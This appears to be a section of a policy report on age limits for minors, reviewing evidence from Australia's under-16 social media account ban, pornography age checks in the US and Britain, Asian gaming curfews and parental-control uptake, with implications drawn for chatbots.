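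A perfect medicine cap deprives a toddler of nothing useful. But a teenager may get homework help or some comfort from a chatbot, and exclusion takes that away from the same person it protects. Driving also benefits teenagers, which is one reason lawmakers chose to license them in stages instead of banning them from driving until 21. Of the physical cases, graduated licensing is probably the closest model for a separate teenage version of a chatbot.

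Causation is the largest gap. When a child dies after swallowing a grandparent's heart medicine, there is little dispute about the cause, so Rodgers could count such deaths. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot has many possible causes. Carpenter and Dobkin's method could help because it requires only a sharp age limit and good records, not agreement on what caused each death. Researchers could compare teenagers just below and just above a chatbot's minimum age. But the method works only if use rises sharply at that age. If most teenagers below the limit already use the chatbot, or if the company guesses ages and is often wrong by a year or two, use will rise very little at that age.

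## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to require large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law, the Social Media Minimum Age Act, does not cover chatbots, but it is the largest trial so far of excluding minors from a digital product. Its sharp age limit and known starting date make it easier to study than most internet regulation.

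### What the law requires

Social media companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. When the law began, a company that did not could be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). Neither children who have accounts nor their parents face a penalty. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists ten platforms that the regulator considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

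Each company chooses its own method of age assurance. Before the start date, the regulator told companies that a self-declared age would not be enough by itself, and that they should find and remove under-16s' existing accounts as well as block new ones. The law requires "reasonable steps" but, unlike the US standard for medicine caps, sets no maximum for the share of children who may get through.

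The law also applies only to accounts. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* that young people can still see public content that requires no account. A 13-year-old who loses her YouTube account can still watch YouTube videos, but she can no longer post or comment, and her recommendations are probably less personalised. The restriction therefore has some value, but it is much weaker than the phrase "social media ban" suggests.

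### Accounts and use after three months

The regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each, in November and December 2025. It surveyed 1,021 of these pairs again in March and April 2026. The results below cover the 803 children who were still under 16. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and reviewed the findings. The evaluation had no comparison group, so the figures also reflect anything else that changed over those months.

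| Measure | Before the law | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use (among children who used it) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
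| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, or a fifth. Use fell by only a twentieth, mainly because most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. Out of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law but not three months later. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without their own account, and three had stopped. Another 37 had an account at both times, and five had gained one. Children reported using social media about as often as before, although boys reported a small decline.

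A child who loses one account may also still have another. Among children who had an account before the law, 34.7% told the eSafety Commissioner that a platform had shut one down, but only about a quarter ended up with no account. Account ownership fell clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, but the declines on Instagram and Facebook were small enough to be due to chance.

Counts of removed accounts therefore overstate the law's effect. The government put the total at more than 5 million by June 2026, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 1,536,000 removals in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and roughly half of them had an account before the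 law. The 5 million must include several accounts per child, and probably many unused accounts.

### Why children still had accounts

The regulator asked the children who still had accounts why they still had them, and they could give more than one reason. The most common reason, given by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. On YouTube, 48.7% of account holders gave this reason, compared with 28.2% on Facebook.

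The second most common reason, at 37.1%, was that the account listed the child's age as 16 or over. The child circumvented the ban in these cases, but the platform also failed, because the regulator had warned companies not to rely on the age users state. In 18.2% of cases, a platform had checked the child's age and got it wrong. Smaller groups had deceived a check in some other way (12.0%), had help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing the old one (8.5%) or hidden which country they were in (7.4%).

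So relatively few children needed the more elaborate methods. More might use them if the checks became stricter, since children have no reason to learn how to defeat a check they never face. The low figures for these methods are therefore a poor guide to their use under stricter checks.

### What parents know

An earlier survey of parents by the regulator made the law look more effective. The share who said their children had accounts fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a relative fall of 37%, which is nearly twice the fall that children reported.

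The most likely explanation is that parents had lost track of their children's accounts. Before the law, about 77% of parents whose children used social media knew or thought that their children used it. Three months after the law, about 67% did. If parents' knowledge of accounts fell in the same proportion, a survey of parents would show a true fall of 20% as a fall of about 30%. This would explain more than half of the gap between the two surveys. Differences in the samples and the wording of the questions may explain the rest.

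Parents' growing unawareness may also be harmful, because a child who is not supposed to have an account may be slower to tell a parent when something goes wrong on it. One parent told the eSafety Commissioner that the law had "taught them to be sneaky". The increase in unawareness was concentrated among parents of girls and of younger children. Among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds who used social media, the share who did not know rose from 35.4% to 49.1%.

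This looks like the lulling effect that Viscusi described in parents who trusted childproof caps. Some parents may assume that the law has dealt with the problem, and some children may now be hiding what they do. The regulator suggests instead that heavy news coverage in late 2025 had made parents unusually attentive just before the law began. Parents' awareness of messaging, gaming and chatbot use did not change, so they had not become less attentive to everything their children did online. But that does not separate the lulling effect from the effect of the news coverage. A later survey would help.

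### Displacement and wellbeing

Children's daily use of messaging services rose by 12 percentage points after the ban, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. The share using Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, but the share using Reddit, which the law covered, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%.

The evidence that messaging replaced social media is weak. Girls used messaging services more often but used social media just as often as before. Some of the increase in messaging could also be seasonal, since children in term have classmates and assignments to discuss. The first survey took place at the end of the Australian school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second during term. The eSafety Commissioner suspects that this timing explains why children reported more homework in the second survey.

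Use of AI chatbots, assistants and companions did not change significantly. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23–40% of adolescents, depending on age, thought they were spending less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8–12% thought they were spending more. These are impressions from memory, but they don't suggest that large numbers of adolescents quickly moved from social media to chatbots.

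That is only mildly reassuring, because children have to lose access before they look for a substitute, and only about 3% of children had lost an account and stopped using restricted platforms. In the model of net harm, the share of minors blocked, b, was too small to measure the share who move elsewhere, d. A ban that actually kept 15-year-olds off TikTok might still send many of them to chatbots.

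The results on wellbeing have the same weakness. After three months, children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing were much the same, as were their sport, time with friends and family conflict over technology. When the regulator asked how the law had affected them, 65.4% of children reported no effect, 19.9% a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before it began, 43.8% had expected it to be bad for them. Since most children went on using social media as before, these figures are very weak evidence about whether using less of it would do them good. They also do not show that the ban harmed many children, though some described missing group chats about sport or schoolwork, or feeling cut off from friends.

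Families' beliefs about everyone else did change. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell by 11 percentage points, far more than actual use did, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to go along with other parents. This gives some support to Albanese's argument that a national rule makes it easier for a parent to say no. One parent who had never allowed social media wrote that the law "has made saying no so much easier". Still, parents were just as worried as before that their own child would be left out, and the shift in beliefs may come more from months of public discussion than from the law. The shift may well fade if children find that most of their friends still have accounts.

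### The comparison at the 16th birthday

Barnes and colleagues tried to overcome the lack of a comparison group by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, as Carpenter and Dobkin had done with drinkers at 21. They surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the law began, and 408 of them again about three months later. If the law worked, social media use should jump at the 16th birthday. They found no detectable jump in daily use or in time spent.

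The study was far too small to show that the law had no effect, though newspapers and politicians could easily read the result that way. When planning the study, the researchers assumed that the law would produce a 45-percentage-point difference in daily use, for example 45% of adolescents on one side of the birthday and 90% on the other. Few public health laws have an effect that large within three months. The researchers calculated that a sample of 450 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

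The sample was smaller still because the method uses only people close to the age limit. The comparison of daily use included 49 adolescents below 16 and 38 above. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83. That range is compatible with almost any effect, including a near-total end to daily use among 15-year-olds. Barnes and colleagues call the study underpowered and do not rule out a modest but meaningful reduction. They also note that other things change for Australians at 16, such as being allowed to start learning to drive, and that these changes could affect their social media use regardless of the ban.

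The simple before-and-after figures are more informative. A small reduction in social media use among 14- and 15-year-olds is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Daily use in that group fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80% to 89%, so the gap between the groups grew from 2 points to 20. If the law were responsible, the gap should have widened more for daily use of the restricted platforms themselves. It widened less, from 12 points to 20, as use fell from 77% to 65% in the younger group and from 89% to 85% in the older group. The sample was also far from random, since the researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements and two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales.

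The study gives clearer evidence of how many under-16s were still using restricted platforms despite the law. More than 85% had used one in the previous week. Among these users, 54% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of 14- and 15-year-olds had their own account. The younger group more often used somebody else's account (29%, compared with 9% of the older group), and 15% to 19% had an account with false details.

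About two-thirds of the under-16s who used these platforms had encountered some kind of age check. The most common was just a question about their age, a method the regulator had ruled insufficient. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the platforms had asked 39% for their age, 27% for a selfie or other picture, and 11% for a photo of an official identity document.

### A failed policy or an unimplemented one

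Critics of age limits can cite this evidence to argue that bans do not work, because teenagers badly want to be where their friends are, social media is part of their routine, and companies have designed it to hold their attention. Barnes and colleagues also consider this explanation, and think lawmakers may need to address more of the reasons adolescents use these platforms.

The age-assurance industry, which sells the checks, replies that platforms barely switched them on. On this view, Australia has not yet tried a ban, so its results don't discredit age checks. The industry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulator reached much the same conclusion, and the 50.2% figure is good evidence for it.

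If platforms had checked every child who said that nobody had asked their age, and the checks had caught them all, account ownership would have fallen from 52.4% to about 21%, a drop of 60% instead of the actual 20%. If a third of the newly checked children had got through, it would have fallen to about 28%, a drop of nearly half. These estimates somewhat overstate the drop, because a child may hold one account that nobody checked and another that stayed open after a check. They also cover only accounts, and most of the children who lost all their accounts went on using the platforms without one.

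The reply is right about the size of the gap, but it places too little blame on the policy. Somebody has to implement any safeguard, and lawmakers can make that more or less likely. Australia's law gave the task to companies that lose users when they do it well, let them choose the method, and set no measurable target, so slow and partial compliance was predictable. Barnes and colleagues suggest that Australia's "reasonable steps" may need to be more specific. One way to do this would be to publish a limit on the share of under-16s with accounts and have an independent body measure that share every year.

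Supporters of the law could also explain away any bad result by saying "it was never properly implemented", so they should say in advance what would change their minds. One reasonable test is whether, once nearly all under-16s have faced a real age check, most still have accounts or use the platforms just as much without an account. If so, the policy itself will have failed. How accurate the checks can be is a separate question that matters at least as much for chatbots, and ChatGPT's age-prediction system gives some evidence on it.

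Newer data suggest that Australia had not reached that point by the middle of 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, surveyed in July. Only 60 had received an age-verification request from any platform, 57 had lost an account, and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, but the ban had been in effect for seven months, so a slow start no longer explains much. Either the platforms were still not checking most teenagers, or they were checking them without their noticing and letting them through.

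The regulator collected its own six-month data in June and July 2026 but does not appear to have published the results. It planned more surveys for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and Barnes and colleagues' 12-month follow-up was due in December 2026. The regulator's later surveys should be much more useful than its first, because they will include more children and allow a comparison between those who lost their accounts and those who kept them.

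### Enforcement and the spread of similar laws

The Australian government has responded to these findings by seeking tougher enforcement against platforms. It still defends the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence of what companies had done to keep under-16s out. According to AdNews, the regulator could also demand documents from app stores and age-assurance firms to check platforms' claims about their systems. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

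By October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over the age limit, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) describes a separate class action against Meta. The government's suit matters more here because a judgment would give companies their first clear idea of what "reasonable steps" means.

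The law might not survive the legal challenges that Australia's highest court heard in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Reddit, one of the challengers, argued that the law was badly thought out and severely restricted political debate (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026).

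Without waiting for the results, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Barnes and colleagues add Denmark, Poland, Slovenia and Malaysia to the countries considering them. The British government's plan, announced that month, broadly follows Australia's but adds further restrictions. It would stop platforms from offering their services to under-16s. If the final law keeps that wording, it could cover viewing without an account, which is how most of the Australian children who lost all their accounts kept using the platforms.

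Courts have reached different conclusions about such laws. France's top court struck down a ban for under-15s in August 2026, five months before it was due to begin, according to *French Top Court Gets It Right, Strikes Down Social Media Ban* (Collings, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the ban. In October, a US appeals court let Florida enforce a law that keeps under-14s off social media with addictive features. The judges reasoned that the law does not regulate what the sites publish and so does not violate the constitutional right to free speech, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Unlike Australia's law, Florida's applies only to products with particular design features, a difference that matters for chatbots. A company might be able to escape the law by removing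 those features, so the age limit could push companies to change their products.

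## Age checks on pornography and time limits on online games

Australia's ban is too new to show where children go once they lose access. Age checks on pornography and time limits on games have longer records, and researchers have tracked what people did after both were introduced. *AI & Child Safety*, an essay on AI policy by Leicht, goes too far in concluding from such cases that age limits and content gates "exist everywhere and really work nowhere". The US pornography laws cut adults' viewing by only about a tenth, but British age checks seem to keep many children off the sites that use them, and Chinese minors probably spend less time gaming than they used to.

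### US state laws and the Supreme Court

Louisiana's law requiring age checks on pornography sites, the first of its kind, took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states have since followed. Most of these laws cover websites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. The sites must verify that each visitor is 18 or over, usually through a government document or a commercial checking service. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that a threshold based on the share of pornographic material makes no sense for a chatbot, which generates each reply on the spot and has no library to measure.

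The largest sites responded in opposite ways. Pornhub blocked visitors from nearly every state with a law, adults included, instead of checking their ages. It stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside service could confirm that a visitor was over 18 without revealing much else. XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, ignored the laws, probably because US states would struggle to enforce them abroad. A site that blocks everyone excludes minors as fully as a perfect age check would, so the laws tested the strictest form of exclusion, but only at some sites.

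In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law by six votes to three. The law makes adults prove their age before they see material they have a right to see, and the challengers wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means of reaching its goal. The majority applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, because it considered the burden on adults incidental to the state's power to keep minors away from material that is obscene for them. The ruling is about sexual material, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for chatbots, whose output is mostly not sexual.

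### What people searched for

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data to estimate the laws' effects. It uses a synthetic-control method, because states such as Texas and California differ in too many ways besides the law for a direct comparison to be reliable. In its basic form, this method combines several states that have no law into an artificial comparison state, with the mix chosen so that its searches closely match those of the real state before the law began. If the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect. The paper uses a version that can handle many states whose laws began on different dates.

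After a first look at Louisiana, they also registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering result later. They repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a different start date. This produced 3,200 estimates, and the pattern held.

In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs (virtual private networks, which can make a device appear to be somewhere else) rose by 23.6%, and searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3%. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell, but that people adapted mainly by moving to sites that did not check ages.

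These percentages can't be added together. Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 48% rise for XVideos may represent far fewer searches than a 51% fall for Pornhub. Google also works out location from a device's internet address, so someone in Texas who searches for Pornhub through a VPN may count as being in another state. The 51% fall therefore includes some people who never stopped watching.

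The bigger problem is that the data cover people of all ages, while the laws are meant to protect minors. Suppose that minors make a tenth of all searches for Pornhub. A 51% fall could then mean that every minor and 46% of adults stopped searching, or that no minors and 57% of adults did. The search data would look the same in both cases, although the law would have succeeded in the first and failed in the second.

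### Where the viewing time went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used better data, from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users whose devices record the sites they visit. The panel also records each device's home state, so viewing through a VPN remains visible. The paper compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, for about two months after each shutdown. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites.

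| What happened to the viewing time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Continued at sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued at restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

These results fit the model of net harm well if we use hours of viewing as a proxy for harm. The gate blocked 20 of the 100 hours, so b is 0.2. Half of the blocked hours moved to other sites, so d is 0.5. If those sites are as harmful as Pornhub, r is 1 and the laws removed 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 10%, of the harm. The reduction falls to 5% if they are one and a half times as harmful, and to zero if they are twice as harmful.

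Nobody has measured r. Critics of the laws think it is well above 1, and Tech Policy Press warns that minors who switch sites may see more extreme material. But almost all the displaced hours in the panel went to XVideos and XNXX, large sites similar to Pornhub, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to obscure ones. This suggests that r is not far above 1, at least for adults, but doesn't establish it, because viewing hours don't show what people watched.

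The values of b and d also come from adults, because the panel includes no devices that belong to minors. Brown and colleagues found mixed indirect evidence about how minors responded. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may respond like this younger group. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, possibly because some of the viewers were children using the family computer. No group they examined cut its viewing by more than 15%.

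The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The 10% figure is therefore a rough guide even for adults.

The table does show that the largest gap was noncompliance by sites. Half of the viewing time was at sites that never applied the law, so more accurate age checks at other sites would not have affected it. If every site in the top 25 had blocked access, VPN use had stayed at about 60% of the time spent on blocked sites, and all other viewing had stopped, total viewing would have fallen by about 40% instead of 10%. This estimate is optimistic, since more people might have turned to VPNs or smaller sites, but it suggests that lawmakers would gain more from making sites comply than from refining the checks.

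### Britain's age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to that. It has no one-third threshold, and a single national regulator, Ofcom, can investigate and fine sites based abroad. Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025, and sites where users upload it have had to do so since July 2025. The July rules also require services that allow material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use age checks to keep it from children.

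The checks must be "highly effective". Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including face-based age estimation, matching a face to an identity document, and checks through a bank, credit card or mobile phone company. Face-based estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks at the pornography sites that Ofcom examined. Nearly all the sites that used it applied a "challenge age", so anyone who looks only slightly over 18 has to pass a second check.

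By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British visitors. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the US laws, check ages in Britain. Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 sites, and 73% of those sites had added checks or blocked British users. In September Ofcom (2026) began to investigate whether Pornhub's owner had complied.

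Age checks are less common on less popular pornography sites, and they gradually cover less of the market if they drive users to sites without checks. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography sites. Among roughly 200 of the more popular ones, about 90% of the busiest had checks, but no more than a quarter of the least busy did. Traffic to sites with checks fell sharply after July 2025, while 10 of the 17 unchecked sites that Ofcom followed gained visitors. Since January 2026, the number of sites with checks in the top 100 has been falling because unchecked sites have become more popular.

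### What British children did

Ofcom also has data on children, which the US studies lack. *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used software installed on children's devices to track 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. During their 28 days, 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of these visited only sites with age checks, and the other half visited at least one site without them.

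A visit here means opening a page for at least one second, so the figures include children who saw only a request to prove their age. Sixty-five percent of visits lasted less than ten seconds. If none of the children in the first group got past a check, about half of those who reached a pornography site probably saw no pornography there. This estimate may understate the benefit, because it leaves out any children who had already given up looking, or overstate it, because some visits were probably accidental.

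Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of tracking, so the share of children who visited pornography sites before the checks began can't be compared with the share afterward. Only five children visited such sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, which is good evidence that the check worked at that site. But four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on pornography sites in the first round, all on Pornhub. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one with no age check.

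These five children are too few to estimate d, but their behaviour is familiar. A child who meets an age check goes back to the search engine and tries the next result. About 30% of the children's visits came from search engines. When Ofcom ran general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page were sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on this. Changing the search results would be a passive measure, and it would help even if most of the 20,000 sites never complied.

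One child, whom Ofcom left out of its averages, accounted for more than half of the panel's time on pornography sites. The child visited sites of sexually explicit drawings and animations on 23 of the 28 days. There were seven such sites, and none checked ages. This is an extreme case of the concentrated harm that age checks can miss.

Children's wider experience online has changed little. In Ofcom's surveys of 11- to 17-year-olds, 70% in spring 2025 and 73% in late 2025 remembered seeing some kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that Ofcom reached the same conclusion in October about the first nine months of the rules. The surveys also cover bullying, violence, self-harm and hate, much of which children see on social media, so the results are not strong evidence against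 age checks on pornography sites. Several social media companies rely first on age prediction. Ofcom doubts that it works well enough and thinks some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children.

The tracking study also includes no one older than 14, and older teenagers are probably harder to keep out. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks meant to exclude them.

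### Who uses VPNs

VPN use jumped when the British checks began. Leicht says there is substantial evidence that minors drove much of the increase, but he cites none. Adults also had an obvious reason to use VPNs, which was to avoid showing a pornography site their face or identity document. Download counts don't distinguish minors from adults.

Surveys give a better idea of how many children use VPNs to evade age checks. According to Ofcom, 25% of British children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of children said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. The tracking study can't show how many did, because turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking software. Still, 5% is far from mass evasion, and in Australia too, only a small minority of the children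 who kept their accounts said they had hidden their location.

That may be because children have not needed VPNs. As long as search engines also list sites without age checks, switching sites is easier than using a VPN to appear to be somewhere else. If regulators closed off those sites, more children would probably learn to use VPNs. This use could become substantial, since US adults watched about 60% of their former hours on restricted sites through VPNs.

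### Night-time bans and time limits on games

The South Korean and Chinese governments tried to limit when minors play online games. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea's shutdown law barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. The law seems to have made little difference to how long teenagers slept or spent online. It largely left out phone games, which became more popular while it was in force, so a teenager who lost access to a computer game could often play on a phone instead.

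China went further. From November 2019, it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on weekdays and three hours on holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., according to TechSpot. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, using data from August 2019 to January 2020. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion user profiles and came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, according to Shen in the *South China Morning Post*. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, according to PocketGamer.biz.

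Heavy play did not fall. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules as before (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice, so they do not claim that the rules made things worse. An analysis of the 2021 rules gave a similar result.

This result is less decisive than the sample size makes it look. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the 2.4 billion profiles cannot each be a different player, and a child who moves between devices or accounts may be counted several times. Like the Google data, the profiles are anonymous and cover adults as well as minors. If minors were a small share of heavy players, their play could have fallen a lot without much effect on the total. The threshold for heavy play is also so high that if a 13-year-old went from three hours a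 day to one, the change would not appear in the results.

Studies of minors themselves suggest otherwise. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a nationally representative survey and found that the 2021 limits sharply reduced minors' daily gaming time. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also found that most adolescents complied, and that both lighter and heavier players cut back. Children may not admit in a survey to breaking a national rule, but these studies at least looked at the people the rule was for, and on balance the 2021 limits probably did reduce minors' play. China also requires players to register games under their real names, an advantage that most governments lack.

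Wang found no measurable improvement in minors' school results, study effort or health after their gaming time fell. Their total internet use fell too, so they did not simply replace games with other time online, which would have been the usual explanation. Gaming may have been doing less harm to the average child than the government believed, or the children it seriously harmed may have been too few to change the average.

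## Parental controls on social media and chatbots

Parental controls let each family set its own limits, whereas China's government set the same gaming hours for every child. Parents can act on things that lawmakers and companies can't easily know, such as a child's real age, her bedtime and whether she has been unhappy lately. But on the social media platforms that have disclosed figures, few parents use the controls, and there is little evidence about how well they work for those who do.

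### What the controls do

The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, divides parental controls into three groups. Phones, computers and games consoles have their own controls, which can block downloads or shut the device off at a set hour. In individual apps, parents usually link their account to the child's and can then set time limits, restrict messages, switch features off and see some of what the child does. Separate monitoring apps scan a child's messages and photos and alert the parent to anything worrying.

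Nearly all of these are active measures, but some take much more effort than others. A parent sets a bedtime limit once, and it then works every night. An activity report protects a child only if a parent keeps reading it and knows how to respond. An alert requires a parent to set it up and then respond well, possibly during a crisis.

The work also grows with the number of apps. American teenagers use about 40 on average, according to the California State Assembly, and each platform's controls cover only that platform. A stranger can meet a child in a game, then move the conversation to Discord and then to Instagram, and no single set of controls lets the parent see all three. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies teenagers and technology, called setting up the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration".

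### How many families use them

Some of the best figures on the use of parental controls come from written answers that companies gave the US Senate in March 2024, which NBC News reported in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. Discord had linked 15,500 children's accounts to a parent's, while about 2.7 million Americans under 18 used it each month. Snapchat had linked 400,000 teenagers' accounts, out of 60 million daily users under 18 worldwide. X had no parental controls, and Meta and TikTok did not give detailed data. The table adds the other figures that the California State Assembly collected.

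| Product | What the figure measures | Date | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | US users under 18 with a linked parent | March 2024 | At most 0.6% |
| Snapchat | Daily users under 18 with a linked parent | March 2024 | About 0.7% |
| Instagram | Teenagers' accounts with supervision switched on | End of 2022 | Under 10% |
| Smartphones | Parents who use screen-time controls | 2025 | 47% |
| Desktop computers | Parents who use controls | 2025 | 46% |
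| Games consoles | Parents who use controls | 2025 | 35% |

The gap between platforms and devices is real but probably smaller than it looks. The platform figures count accounts, while the device figures come from a survey of parents, some of whom may have turned on a control years ago and forgotten it. The platform figures are also old, and Discord had offered its tools for less than a year. Still, uptake on Discord would have to rise more than fifteenfold to reach a tenth of its minors. Uptake also seems to have been low on Meta's virtual-reality products. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that the company's own data showed people overwhelmingly did not use parental supervision there.

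When Ipsos (2023), a polling company, asked parents why they did not use the controls, 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions. Only 29% did not know about the tools, and 13% thought the tools did not work. Better advertising and simpler menus might therefore help a minority of these parents, but most do not think they have a problem to solve. Many are probably right, though others may trust their children without knowing much about what they do online, as the surveys of Australian parents suggest.

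A more promising approach is to turn the limits on by default. exchange4media's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri defends Meta's teen safety record in addiction trial* reports that only about 1.8% of teenagers had opted into Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders before Meta made them a default in 2024. Teenagers made that choice rather than parents, but it shows how few people turn on an optional safeguard.

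In August 2026, Meta agreed to a proposed settlement with US states that applies this idea to parental controls. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 would by default get two hours a day on Meta's social media and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either limit. The protection would stay in place if a parent did nothing, so it is largely a passive measure. Experts quoted in Henry's *Will Meta's changes really protect young users?* welcomed the change for much the same reason. But the limits would reach only accounts that Meta recognises as belonging to minors, so they would depend on age assurance in a way that ordinary parental controls do not.

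### Project MYST

Few good studies test whether parental controls work. The California State Assembly quotes a 2023 review by Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, who found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after parents began using controls. That study found no effect. Most of the research had asked parents whether they were satisfied with the controls.

Meta had some evidence of its own from Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), a study it conducted with the University of Chicago of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. Meta never published the study. Parts of it became public in early 2026, when lawyers suing the company in Los Angeles and New Mexico presented them in court, so most of what outsiders know comes from passages that Meta's opponents chose.

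The survey asked teenagers how attentive they were to their social media use and how well they could control it. The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes passages stating that parental and household factors had "little association" with this attentiveness. Parental supervision had no association with attentiveness or control, whether parents or teenagers reported it. Teenagers who had been through more hardship, such as bullying or closeness to a problem drinker, reported less attentiveness. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*, one in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms.

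The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, takes this to mean that parental supervision has no measurable effect, but that does not follow. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist whom New Mexico hired as an expert witness, told jurors that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them. She meant this as a defence of parents, but it also makes the missing association hard to interpret. Suppose that some teenagers would spend four hours a day on Instagram if unsupervised, and their parents get them down to two. Other teenagers spend two hours a day anyway, so their parents do not intervene. A survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though supervision had halved the first group's use.

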